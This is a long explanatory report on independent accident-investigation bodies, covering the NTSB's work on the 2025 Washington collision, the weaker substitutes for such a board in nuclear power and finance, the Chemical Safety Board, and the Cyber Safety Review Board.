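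Pilots worried that their employers would listen to cockpit recordings. Early rules let crews erase the tape after a safe flight, and American law later restricted publication of the recordings. Audio could also be lost because the recorder wrote over it, at first every thirty minutes and later every two hours. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing in January 2024, nobody stopped the recorder in time, and the NTSB listed the loss of the cockpit audio among the safety issues in its report. In May 2024, Congress ordered recorders that keep 25 hours of audio.

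### The Washington collision, step by step

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight hit an American Airlines regional jet, operated by PSA Airlines, as the jet came in to land at Reagan National Airport. The investigation took almost exactly a year.

An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the NTSB of any accident and of some serious incidents in which nobody is hurt, such as a fire in flight. The operator must also preserve the wreckage and records until the board takes custody of them. Until then, people may move wreckage only to rescue someone, protect the public or save the evidence from further damage. In this case, divers recovered the recorders from the bottom of the Potomac within days, and salvage crews lifted out the helicopter on 6 February.

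The board's investigation has priority over those of other federal agencies unless the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chairman, concludes that an intentional crime caused the crash. Investigators can enter premises, test equipment and issue subpoenas enforceable in federal court. They often get what they want by complaining publicly instead. In March 2024, two months after the Alaska Airlines accident, the chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing had still not named the 25 people on its door crew. Boeing supplied the names the same day.

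Much of an investigation's technical knowledge comes through the *party system*, in which manufacturers, operators and others supply experts who work under the board's rules. The board had 416 employees in September 2025 and takes on more than 1,300 new domestic accidents a year, so it could hardly employ a specialist for every type of engine. The parties to the Washington collision investigation included the FAA, the army, PSA and the unions for pilots and controllers. A party may not send lawyers or insurers as representatives, and may not release information without permission. The parties help establish the facts and can submit their own view of the cause, but board staff write the analysis and board members vote on it.

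The people who know most about a failed part also work for the company that may have to pay for the failure. RAND, a research institute that reviewed the board in the late 1990s, warned that the prospect of lawsuits gave parties a reason to steer investigations, and urged the board to use more outside experts. The board's main safeguard is that rival parties watch one another, so an airline's engineers will notice if the manufacturer's engineers leave something out. The board can also punish a party that breaks the rules. In June 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company told journalists unpublished details of the Alaska Airlines case.

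The board acted on some findings before the investigation ended. Helicopters flying at the maximum height for their route could pass as little as 75 feet below an airliner descending to the runway in question. The investigators also searched records of earlier flights and found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 on which an airliner and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Each was a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The FAA had held the data all along. On 7 March 2025 the board issued two urgent recommendations to restrict the route, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately.

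That summer the board questioned witnesses in public for 33 hours over three days. It eventually put more than 19,000 pages of evidence in its public docket, where outsiders can use them to check its reasoning. In January 2026 the members voted in public on the probable cause. Besides the FAA's failures over the route, they cited controllers who had lost track of the situation under a heavy workload, and the army's failure to warn its pilots about errors in their altitude readings (Eno Center for Transportation, *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*). The full report had 74 findings and 50 recommendations.

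### Turning a recommendation into law

The most disputed recommendation concerns ADS-B, a system aircraft use to share their positions. In busy airspace, the FAA requires most aircraft to have ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. It doesn't require ADS-B In, which lets pilots see and hear warnings about nearby traffic. The board has asked for an ADS-B In requirement repeatedly over two decades, including after two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019.

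Investigators' simulations showed that with ADS-B In, the airliner's crew would have heard a warning 59 seconds before the collision over the Potomac and another at 35 seconds (NTSB, 2026). The helicopter was not broadcasting its position that night, but ground stations can relay radar positions to aircraft with a receiver. Homendy told the Senate that the accident would not have happened if the airliner had carried ADS-B In. The simulation makes her claim plausible, but it is a confident one, since it depends on how the two pilots would have responded to a minute's warning.

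In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. Sam Graves, the Republican who chaired the House transport committee, objected to the burden on private pilots. Homendy answered that a portable receiver could cost as little as $400 and that American Airlines had fitted the equipment to 298 airliners at around $50,000 each. She added that no cost estimate could compare with a human life.

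Regulators routinely weigh costs against lives, which is one reason to keep investigators' recommendations non-binding. Investigators say what would have prevented the accident, and regulators decide whether the measure is worth its cost, though the danger is that they can put off that decision for twenty years.

The House produced a rival bill, the ALERT Act. In February 2026 the board published a letter saying it could not support the bill, with a side-by-side comparison of the bill's text and the board's recommendations. Over the following weeks the sponsors met the board and rewrote the bill. The NTSB then accepted, in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026), that the version of 24 March would address its recommendations once the agencies had done the work. The board could not compel Congress to act, but a detailed public report made it easy to show where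 the bill fell short.

The House passed its version, and on 17 November 2026 negotiators for the two chambers agreed on the civil provisions but were still arguing about military aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). They settled that too on 7 December. The compromise would require ADS-B In by 2031 (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). It would also stop the military from using an exemption for sensitive missions to hide routine flights (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*). Its sponsors hoped to attach it to a large spending bill before the end of the year, but neither chamber had yet voted on it.

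By then more than 22 months had passed since the collision. Parliament had taken eleven weeks to act after Armagh. Meanwhile, the US Army was planning to resume practice flights near the airport, and Homendy was pressing for safety fixes first (Carter (2026), *NTSB chief presses for safety fixes before Army resumes flights near DCA*).

### Can a president dismiss the investigators?

Congress tried to protect the NTSB from politics through both its place in government and the rules for its members. The president nominates and the Senate confirms five members, who serve staggered five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. Under the statute, the president may remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

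On 5 May 2025 a White House official emailed Alvin Brown, the vice chairman, to say that his position had ended, effective immediately. The email gave no reason. Brown sued the following month and later added a claim that the administration had singled out Black officials. The government asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the restriction on removal was unconstitutional. Fortune (2025) reported both positions.

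The judge put the main claim on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the commission's members at will. It overruled a 1935 precedent that dozens of independent agencies had relied on. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it on his behalf. The dissenters replied that the Constitution has no specific provision on removal, and that the ruling upset more than a century of practice.

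Whether this covers accident investigators depends on what counts as executive power, which the Court declined to define fully. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists the Court's examples: issuing binding rules, deciding cases within the agency and suing on the government's behalf. Chief Justice Roberts also acknowledged that some offices might not carry executive power. An investigator who can only make recommendations looks like a good candidate for that exception.

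On 31 October 2026 the district court nevertheless ruled against Brown. It held that NTSB members exercise executive power and that Congress could not shield them from removal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. The board is an awkward test case because, besides investigating, it hears appeals from pilots, mariners and others against penalties and decisions about their licences. It received 284 such aviation cases in 2025. A body that heard no appeals would have a somewhat better argument for protection from removal, although it would probably still want the power to issue subpoenas, which a court might also regard as executive.

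Brown's removal did not visibly soften the board's work. Eight months later, his former colleagues put the FAA first in their account of the Washington collision. The more serious risk is that members will hesitate to criticise an administration that can dismiss them the next day, which would be very hard to detect from outside.

Vacancies could also stop the board from acting, because it needs three members for a quorum. *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Michael Graham's departure would leave three members unless another took office by 2 October. One further dismissal would then prevent the board from voting on a major report. Routine work might continue, since staff issued 1,418 of the 1,436 reports in 2025 under delegated authority, but the members themselves adopt the reports on the biggest accidents.

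## Nuclear power and finance, which have no such body in the United States

American utilities have run nuclear reactors since 1957, and bank failures in the United States go back much further. In both industries a disaster led experts to propose an equivalent of the NTSB, but none was created. Nuclear power instead got new investigators inside the regulator and a private organisation of plant operators, while finance got a temporary commission and a research office.

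### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied cooling water stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds but stuck open for more than two hours, letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Other readings led them to believe that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped and nobody died.

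Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also cut back the emergency water, but their reactor was running at low power and they found the problem after about twenty minutes. The manufacturer and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), knew about this near miss, but neither gave the operators at Three Mile Island a clear warning.

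President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of outsiders under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979. According to Time's *Energy*, the Kemeny Commission found that the utility's training had met the NRC's standards, but that the standards were "shallow". *Three Mile Island* (1980), in which Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed eight investigations, noted that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time and had considered most of them unimportant.

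The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lacked the organisation and management to pursue safety effectively. It proposed replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator and having a separate committee, appointed by the president, monitor the new agency and the industry. President Carter kept the commissioners, but in March 1980 he created a temporary Nuclear Safety Oversight Committee.

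### The board that the NRC did not want

Hal Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, suggested a nuclear accident board to Congressman Morris Udall, who asked the NRC about it in January 1978. Lawroski (1978), the chairman of the agency's reactor safety advisers, replied in June that existing arrangements were adequate for the incidents seen so far. If an accident on the scale of the NTSB's cases ever happened, he wrote, the advisers could hold an independent investigation themselves. Such an accident happened nine months later at Three Mile Island, and President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny to investigate it. The NRC also opposed the board, arguing that nobody had specified the legal status of its recommendations.

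The NRC considered the idea again after Three Mile Island and decided in July 1980 that no board was needed, according to *Task V.C*, the agency's own history of the question. In 1984 Congress ordered the NRC to study the matter. The NRC gave the job to its Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data, according to a memo by the office's director (Heltemes, 1984, in *Study of the Need for an Independent Agency to Investigate Incidents*). The NRC had set up the office in 1979 to look for patterns in events at the plants, so the office was commissioning advice on whether outsiders should take over some of its own work.

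The office hired Brookhaven, a national laboratory in New York State. Brookhaven's *Independent safety organization* describes interviews with people from the industry, the agency and the public sector, and a comparison with aviation. In February 1985 Brookhaven recommended an office of nuclear safety with its own statute, but with a director who would still report to the commissioners. It called the existing investigations "proficient and technically competent", and thought the NRC could make most of the suggested improvements without reorganising. According to one comment in the NRC files on the study, a new organisation would improve the public's perception of the agency but not necessarily its performance.

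In July 1986, three months after the Chernobyl disaster, the NRC's chairman told a House subcommittee that the agency's investigations had no major deficiencies that would justify a separate board. The last serious attempt to create one was a 1988 bill that would have replaced the commissioners with one administrator and set up a Nuclear Reactor Safety Investigations Board. GAO's *Proposal To Reorganize NRC* (1988) generally supported the bill because the existing structure had produced slow or indecisive action on safety. The bill did not become law, but a separate act that year gave the NRC an inspector general, an internal watchdog with some independence from the agency's management.

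The proposals seem to have failed partly because Congress kept asking the NRC whether an independent investigative body was needed. The NRC answered that its own investigators were competent. That was probably true, but competence had not been the main issue when Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1974, and even good engineers inside the NRC could not easily criticise their own agency.

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent board for nuclear weapons sites, which the Department of Energy owned and largely regulated itself. The board advises the energy secretary on public health and safety at those sites, as the Library of Congress' *DNFSB* (2009) explains, and has no authority over commercial power stations. It can investigate events but mostly reviews designs and operations before anything goes wrong. Its recommendations to the secretary,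 like the NTSB's recommendations, require a public answer but can be refused.

### Investigation by the regulator and by rivals

Davis-Besse is a fair test of the NRC's arrangements because it had two more serious events. In June 1985 the plant lost all the water supply to its steam generators for several minutes. The NRC sent a team of staff who had not been closely involved in regulating the plant, and this team became the model for its incident investigation teams. It concluded that the underlying cause was the owner's poor care of its equipment. Incident investigation teams leave enforcement to other staff, so their work is close to a no-blame investigation, except that they belong to the regulator.

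In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining was holding back the water inside. The previous autumn, NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December for an inspection, then agreed to let it run until February. The agency's inspector general, whose office was created in 1988, later concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced the decision. The NRC's chairman disputed this. Without the inspector general, the public might never have heard that criticism from an official investigator.

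The office that analysed operating data was also easy to close. NRC staff (1998) proposed moving most of the agency's independent analysis into the research office for efficiency, and the separate office disappeared in 1999. By contrast, Congress would have had to vote to abolish a board created by statute.

In response to the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities to each plant to watch people work and compare the plant with the best in the industry. INPO grades the plants and discusses the results privately with chief executives. It also studies events at individual plants and circulates the lessons to the rest, which nobody had done properly after the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse.

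There is a strong case for leaving investigation to a regulator or a peer body like INPO. Few people understand reactors well, and most of them already work for the regulator, the utilities or the manufacturers. Visitors from another plant know which shortcuts to look for, and managers may tell them things they would not tell an official whose report will be made public. Utilities also have reason to be strict with one another, because another meltdown could lead the government to close all their plants. After the NRC shut Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant because operators were sleeping on duty, INPO told the company's directors in 1988 that its management needed fundamental change, and the chief executive soon left.

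No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. INPO and the NRC probably helped, but the plants also gained better equipment and training, and nobody can tell how many accidents an independent board would have prevented.

Outsiders cannot check INPO's peer reviews because the evaluations are confidential. The companies INPO evaluates also fund it, and its job does not include reporting publicly on whether the NRC's rules are good enough. Its reviewers visited Davis-Besse repeatedly while the acid was leaking, and they missed the hole too. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #61*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group often critical of the NRC, prefers the NTSB's arrangement because it avoids the regulator's conflict of interest. Together, the American substitutes seem fairly good at finding out why equipment failed or operators made mistakes, but they are much less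 reliable when the regulator helped to cause the problem.

### A safety board for finance

In November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, Andrew Lo proposed an NTSB for finance in his written testimony to Congress, *Hedge Funds, Systemic Risk, and the Financial Crisis of 2007–2008* (Lo, 2008). Lo was a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also worked for a company that managed hedge funds (lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients). He called the proposed body the Capital Markets Safety Board. Its accountants, lawyers and financial engineers would work together on case after case and publish a report on every failed institution. Lo contrasted this with the official report on Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. Several agencies with little experience of such work had written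 that report together, and none of them was in charge.

He developed the argument with two colleagues in a paper published in a journal in 2011. Fielding, Lo and Yang (2010), in *The National Transportation Safety Board*, credited the NTSB's recommendations with a remarkable reduction in transport deaths, and thought other industries could copy how it works. They pointed in particular to the large network of outside experts that the small board can call on. In *New Investigatory Power for the NTSB*, Fuller summarised the appeal for finance as a way to "guard the guardians".

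The party system might be the hardest part to copy in finance. After a crash, the airline and the manufacturer usually both stay in business and can check each other. A failed bank may have no staff left to send, and its former executives may be busy with lawsuits.

Lo also wanted his board to collect confidential data and map the connections between institutions. He claimed that with such a map the board could have forecast the effects of Lehman's failure, and that the savings would have paid for the board for half a century. The NTSB's record offers little support for this claim, because explaining a crash takes a different skill from predicting a panic. Even with the map, the board might have misjudged how frightened people would be.

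### Why a financial crisis is harder to investigate than a crash

After the collision over the Potomac, divers could recover the flight recorders from the river, but the financial crisis of 2007–2008 had no such site to search. The losses began with home loans across the United States, which banks bundled into securities and sold to investors around the world. Insurers and other banks then took bets on whether those securities would fail. Before requesting any documents, an investigator would have to decide which firms to include and how many years to go back.

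Many of the important documents are also secret. Hedge funds rarely patent their trading strategies and instead protect them by keeping their holdings secret. Lo warned that the most inventive funds would close or move abroad if regulators made them reveal their strategies. He suggested collecting coded data from the few large brokers that serve most of the funds. He admitted that without such data, much of his own research on the danger from hedge funds was "indirect and circumstantial". The National Research Council's *Technical Capabilities Necessary for Regulation of Systemic Financial Risk* (2010) lists an equivalent of the NTSB and confidential disclosure of firms' exposures to one another among the steps that might reduce the danger.

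People in markets also react to what investigators publish. A report on a cracked wing doesn't change the wing, but traders who read that one kind of loan caused a crisis will move to another kind. Lo admired the NTSB's frequent press briefings and thought similar ones would have calmed the public in 2008. But the NTSB holds its briefings after the aircraft has crashed, when they can't make the crash worse. If an official confirmed in the middle of a panic that a bank was short of cash, depositors might withdraw their money that afternoon and cause the bank to fail.

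These difficulties apply mostly to whole crises. Single failures are more common and much easier to investigate. Between 2008 and 2012, 465 American banks failed. Some failures are almost as compact as a plane crash. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders and lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Much of the public account came from the securities regulator's order punishing the firm. A memorandum quoted in the Center for Financial Stability's *Using Regulation to Create a Reliable National Market System* argues that this kind of enforcement makes such errors more likely and more severe, and that regulators should borrow anonymous reporting and no-fault investigation from aviation.

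### A commission and a research office

In May 2009 Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, with six members chosen by Democrats and four by Republicans. It could issue subpoenas, but critics later said it used them timidly. Only the six Democratic members supported its January 2011 report (Insurance Journal, 2011). R Street Institute's *Sizing up the FCIC report five years later* counts three separate reports. The majority mainly blamed too little government intervention, three Republicans described many interacting causes, and the fourth blamed government housing policy.

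Honest investigators might also have disagreed about the causes, but probably not so exactly along party lines. The commission was also too late to shape the main reform of financial rules, the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress had passed six months earlier. It then disbanded, so it could not follow up its findings or apply what it had learned to the next failure.

Dodd-Frank created a more permanent body, the Office of Financial Research, inside the Treasury. It collects data and looks for weaknesses in the financial system but does not regulate anyone. Large financial firms fund it through fees. The office does part of what Lo wanted from his data collectors, but nobody gave it the other job he proposed for his board, which was to investigate each failure and publish a report.

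The office is also vulnerable to politics. In 2025 a draft of the federal budget bill would have abolished it, but the Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, blocked the provision (American Banker's *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system*). The administration cut the office instead. The Treasury Department's *Office of Financial Research* budget shows 189 full-time posts in fiscal 2025 and an estimated 72 in 2026, with spending due to fall from $100.5 million to $62 million by 2027. According to Government Executive (2026), the administration has also tried to limit what the office publishes.

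### Four reviews of one bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term government bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. When customers withdrew money, the bank had to sell bonds at a loss, and news of the loss started a run.

The Federal Reserve, the central bank, had supervised Silicon Valley Bank. Within seven weeks of the bank's failure, Fed staff published a 114-page review that criticised the Fed and released supervisory records that are normally confidential. An outside investigator might have needed that long just to obtain the files. But the review did not mention that the bank's chief executive had sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, the regional branch that supervised the bank. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution criticised this omission in American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical.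 Observers aren't so sure*.

The Fed's inspector general published a second review that September, as the law requires when a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund a material amount. This is perhaps the closest thing American banking has to a standing accident investigator. GAO published a third review in March 2024.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, then commissioned a fourth review from a private firm, Starling Trust Sciences. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes it as "not about assigning blame". Several former Fed employees still declined to be interviewed. By June 2026, Bowman had not promised to publish the results. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee and a frequent opponent of Bowman, wrote that two of the earlier reviews had partly blamed the failures on looser rules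 for large banks that Bowman had voted for. Warren also cited press reports that the firm had struggled to get documents and wanted until January 2027 to finish.

The preliminary report appeared in September 2026 and mainly assessed the three reviews before it (Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*). Bowman said it supported changes she was already seeking (Campbell (2026), in *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). By 30 November she was citing the review to Congress when describing her restructuring of bank supervision, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026). She may be right about the changes, but an investigator with the NTSB's powers could have subpoenaed the former employees and published what they said without the Fed's permission.

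## Chemical plants and computer security: two American boards with limited powers

Two later American boards, one for chemical plants and one for computer security, copied parts of the NTSB's design. The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (Chemical Safety Board) has wide legal powers but has rarely had the money or the members to use them fully. The Cyber Safety Review Board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and the government dismissed its members less than three years after they started work.

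### A law without a budget

In December 1984, a Union Carbide pesticide plant at Bhopal in India released a toxic gas that killed more than 2,000 people outright. The company used the same chemical at plants in the United States, and Frank Lautenberg, a senator from New Jersey, feared a similar disaster there. *America's Industrial Accident Investigators* (Johnson, 2017) describes how Lautenberg steered a provision for an investigation board into the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990.

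The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, already investigated chemical accidents. The Senate wanted somebody else to do it because, as it explained in a passage quoted in the Chemical Safety Board's *History*, investigators who also enforce rules tend to focus on violations, "almost to the exclusion of other contributing factors". For example, if a tank explodes because of a chemical reaction that no rule covers, an inspector looking for violations may stop investigating after finding a missing label.

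President George H. W. Bush signed the law on 15 November 1990, but the board did not begin work until January 1998. *Chemical safety board* (Crow, 1998) reported that the Clinton administration opposed paying for it, arguing that it would duplicate the work of the EPA and OSHA. In April 1995 an explosion killed five workers at the Napp Technologies plant in Lodi, New Jersey, near Lautenberg's home. Residents, unions and the state's politicians pressed for the board, and in 1997 a coalition of 79 environmental, labour and health groups campaigned for it. The chemical manufacturers' trade association also supported it, and Congress provided $4 million.

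Chemical manufacturing has no clear first day of public use, so the length of the wait depends heavily on the starting point. In April 1947 a ship carrying ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded beside a chemical plant at Texas City, Texas, and nearly 600 people died. After that disaster, the industry waited 24 years for OSHA, which opened in 1971, and 51 years for an independent investigator, the board. The wait for the board was 13 years if counted from Bhopal.

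### What the law gave the board

The president appoints the Chemical Safety Board's five members, with the Senate's approval, for five-year terms. They must have technical qualifications in fields such as safety engineering or toxicology. According to the statute, reproduced in the board's *Legislative Authority*, the board must investigate accidental releases that kill or seriously injure anyone or cause substantial property damage. An accidental release is an unanticipated emission of a hazardous substance into the air from a "stationary source", such as a factory. The NTSB is mainly responsible for transport accidents.

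The board's investigators can enter the site, take samples, demand documents and summon witnesses. No other agency may review a report before the board publishes it, and nobody may use the board's conclusions in a suit for damages. The EPA and the Secretary of Labor, who oversees OSHA, must reply in writing within 180 days to any recommendation the board sends them and give reasons for any refusal, but companies and state governments don't have to respond.

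Witnesses get less protection than they would from British rail investigators. The statute makes the board's records available to the EPA, the Labor Department and the public. It exempts commercially sensitive information but has no special exemption for witness statements. An operator who opened the wrong valve might therefore worry that officials who could punish his employer would see his account.

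The board also has far too few people for its workload. Johnson estimates that about 250 accidents a year could qualify for investigation, and by 2017 the board had investigated just over 90 in total. It had 39 staff and $9.4 million in 2008, according to GAO (2008).

The board has still found dangers that the regulators had missed, as the Senate hoped it would. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. In its report, the board blamed cost-cutting and poor safety management at BP, but also criticised OSHA for doing too few thorough inspections of such plants. OSHA then started a national programme of refinery inspections.

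The board has found it much harder to get regulators to change their rules. After the Napp explosion, it searched for similar accidents and found 167 over twenty years in which chemicals had reacted out of control, killing 108 people. In 2002 it asked the EPA and OSHA to tighten their rules on reactive chemicals. Industry representatives preferred guidance and training, saying that a list of dangerous combinations would be unwieldy. Fifteen years later neither regulator had acted. David Michaels, who ran OSHA under President Barack Obama, told Johnson that a new standard would take years of technical and economic studies and cost millions. Eric Frumin, a union safety official, thought OSHA could finish one in a couple of years if politicians supported it.

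California provides some evidence for Frumin's view. In August 2012 a corroded pipe failed at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, and the fire sent 15,000 residents to hospitals. The board found that Chevron had known about the corrosion for a decade. In 2017 the state overhauled its refinery rules along the lines the board had recommended, but OSHA did not change the federal rules.

### Twenty-two years without a reporting rule

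In 1990, Congress told the board to write a regulation requiring companies to report accidents, but the board didn't write one. It learned of accidents from the news and from calls to a federal emergency hotline, so it could miss some and had no reliable count.

Environmental groups sued. In February 2019 a federal judge ruled in *Air Alliance Houston v. Chemical Safety Board* that the board had broken the law by failing to issue a reporting rule, and gave it twelve months to do so. The board published *Accidental Release Reporting* on 21 February 2020, more than 29 years after Congress had asked for the rule and 22 years after the board opened. The rule requires a plant's owner or operator to report within eight hours any release that kills someone, puts someone in hospital or causes at least $1 million of property damage.

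This delay was largely the board's own fault, although its small staff had plenty of other work.

### Transocean's challenge

On 20 April 2010 gas escaped from the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean. Eleven people died. The board sent Transocean five subpoenas for answers and records, including documents from the company's internal investigation. Transocean refused to comply fully, arguing that the board had no authority to investigate the accident.

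The company argued mainly that the rig was a vessel, so it could not be a stationary source, and that a clause barred the board from investigating marine oil spills that the NTSB may investigate. Judge Reavley (2014), writing for a divided appeals court in *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated*, rejected both arguments. The rig had eight thrusters to hold it over the well and had stayed there for about two months. The board was investigating the gas release that caused the explosion, not the oil spill that followed.

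Transocean lost at every stage, but the dispute delayed the board by years. According to *Statement from Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso* (Moure-Eraso, 2014), the board served its subpoenas in 2010 and 2011, a district judge ordered Transocean to comply in March 2013, and the appeal ended in September 2014. The courts refused to let Transocean withhold the documents while it appealed. The board published the first two volumes of its report in June 2014 and the last two in April 2016, six years after the explosion. The report included new findings about why the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the sea floor more than five storeys high, had failed to seal the well. A presidential commission had published its own report in January 2011.

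In 2019 a different appeals court supported the board against ExxonMobil, which had withheld records after a 2015 explosion at its refinery in Torrance, California. A company willing to pay for litigation can apparently still delay the board, even if the company eventually loses in court.

### Six proposals to abolish it

President Donald Trump proposed eliminating the board's funding in every year of his first term, but Congress funded the board each time. The board hasn't had all five members since 2011, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*. Claims Journal (2020) reported that it had only one member in 2020, and that even the American Chemistry Council, which lobbies for chemical makers, was asking Congress to make sure the other seats were filled.

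In 2025 the administration tried again to close the board. Its budget office argued that the board "duplicates capabilities" of the EPA and OSHA, according to Control Global's *Chemical Safety Board faces closure* (2025). The Clinton administration had made the same argument. All three agencies send people to the same accidents, but only the board is independent of the regulators. Congress kept the board open with $14 million for fiscal 2026, $400,000 less than the year before, in a law that Trump signed on 23 January 2026. The law firm King & Spalding expected the board to continue its main work with little change, in *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026).

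For fiscal 2027 the administration has again proposed $0 for the Chemical Safety Board, its sixth attempt to end the board's funding. The board had to publish the proposal itself, in its *Budget Request FY 2027*. On 26 May 2026 a chemical storage tank failed at Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026) linked the accident and the proposal. Congress was still working on the year's budget in November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its spending bills.

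Vacancies could stop the board from working even if Congress funds it. Only two members remain, Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026) explains that two members can still conduct business, but a tied vote means no action. A single member could approve the budget but not an investigation report or a safety recommendation. Both terms expire in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. If the president nominates nobody, the board could then have a budget and fewer than 50 employees but no one able to approve their reports.

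The board's statute protects members from dismissal in the same terms as the NTSB's. *Trump v. Slaughter* has probably weakened that protection, especially now that the board has issued a binding rule on reporting, because issuing such rules looks like an executive power. The two members have not obviously become more cautious. While the administration was trying to close their agency, they wrote publicly that the administration's plan to loosen rules on chemical disasters was "a significant step backwards", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Federal Chemical Safety Board Sends Warning on Trump Disaster Policy*.

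### From the Morris worm to an executive order

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. A mistake in its design made it infect the same machines repeatedly until they slowed to a halt. The program reached perhaps 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those then connected.

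The government prosecuted Morris, and the Defense Department paid for a new emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The team helped victims and warned people about security flaws, but nobody had the job of investigating each major attack and publishing what had gone wrong. In 2012, Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, proposed a board to do this.

Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to network software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company, and used it to enter at least nine federal agencies. A private security firm discovered the attack in December 2020. In response, President Biden signed an executive order on 12 May 2021 directing the Department of Homeland Security to set up the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board first met in February 2022, 33 years after the Morris worm.

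Eight of its fifteen founding members were officials from bodies such as the Defense Department, the FBI and the National Security Agency. The other seven came from outside government and included executives from Google, Microsoft, Verizon and the security company Palo Alto Networks. The members kept their ordinary jobs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, supplied the staff and money.

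By the definition used for railways and aircraft, computer security got its first official accident investigator in 2022 but still has no independent one. That investigator was a board inside a department that protects federal networks and regulates the security of some industries, and it could investigate only what the department or the president asked it to.

Biden ordered the board to start with the SolarWinds attack, but Homeland Security gave it a different subject, and the board never reviewed the attack. Officials said others had already studied it closely. In a review, the board would have had to examine why federal agencies, including Homeland Security itself, had failed to notice the intruders for months.

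### Log4j and Lapsus$

The board's first report, in July 2022, covered a flaw in Log4j, free software that records what a program is doing. Volunteers maintain it, and thousands of commercial products include it. In December 2021 the public learned that an attacker could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a particular line of text.

The board collected information from nearly 80 organisations and individuals. It found less serious damage than many experts had feared, but responding to the flaw had taken a great deal of work. One federal department had spent 33,000 hours on it. Many organisations did not know which of their products contained Log4j, so the board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Its recommendations included better lists of the components in each product and more support for volunteer programmers.

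The second report, in August 2023, dealt with Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers. They had broken into some of the world's best-defended technology companies by fairly simple methods. They bribed employees, fooled help desks and persuaded phone companies to transfer victims' numbers to them, which let them receive login codes sent by text message. The board urged companies to stop relying on those codes and telecom regulators to make phone companies check more carefully before transferring a number.

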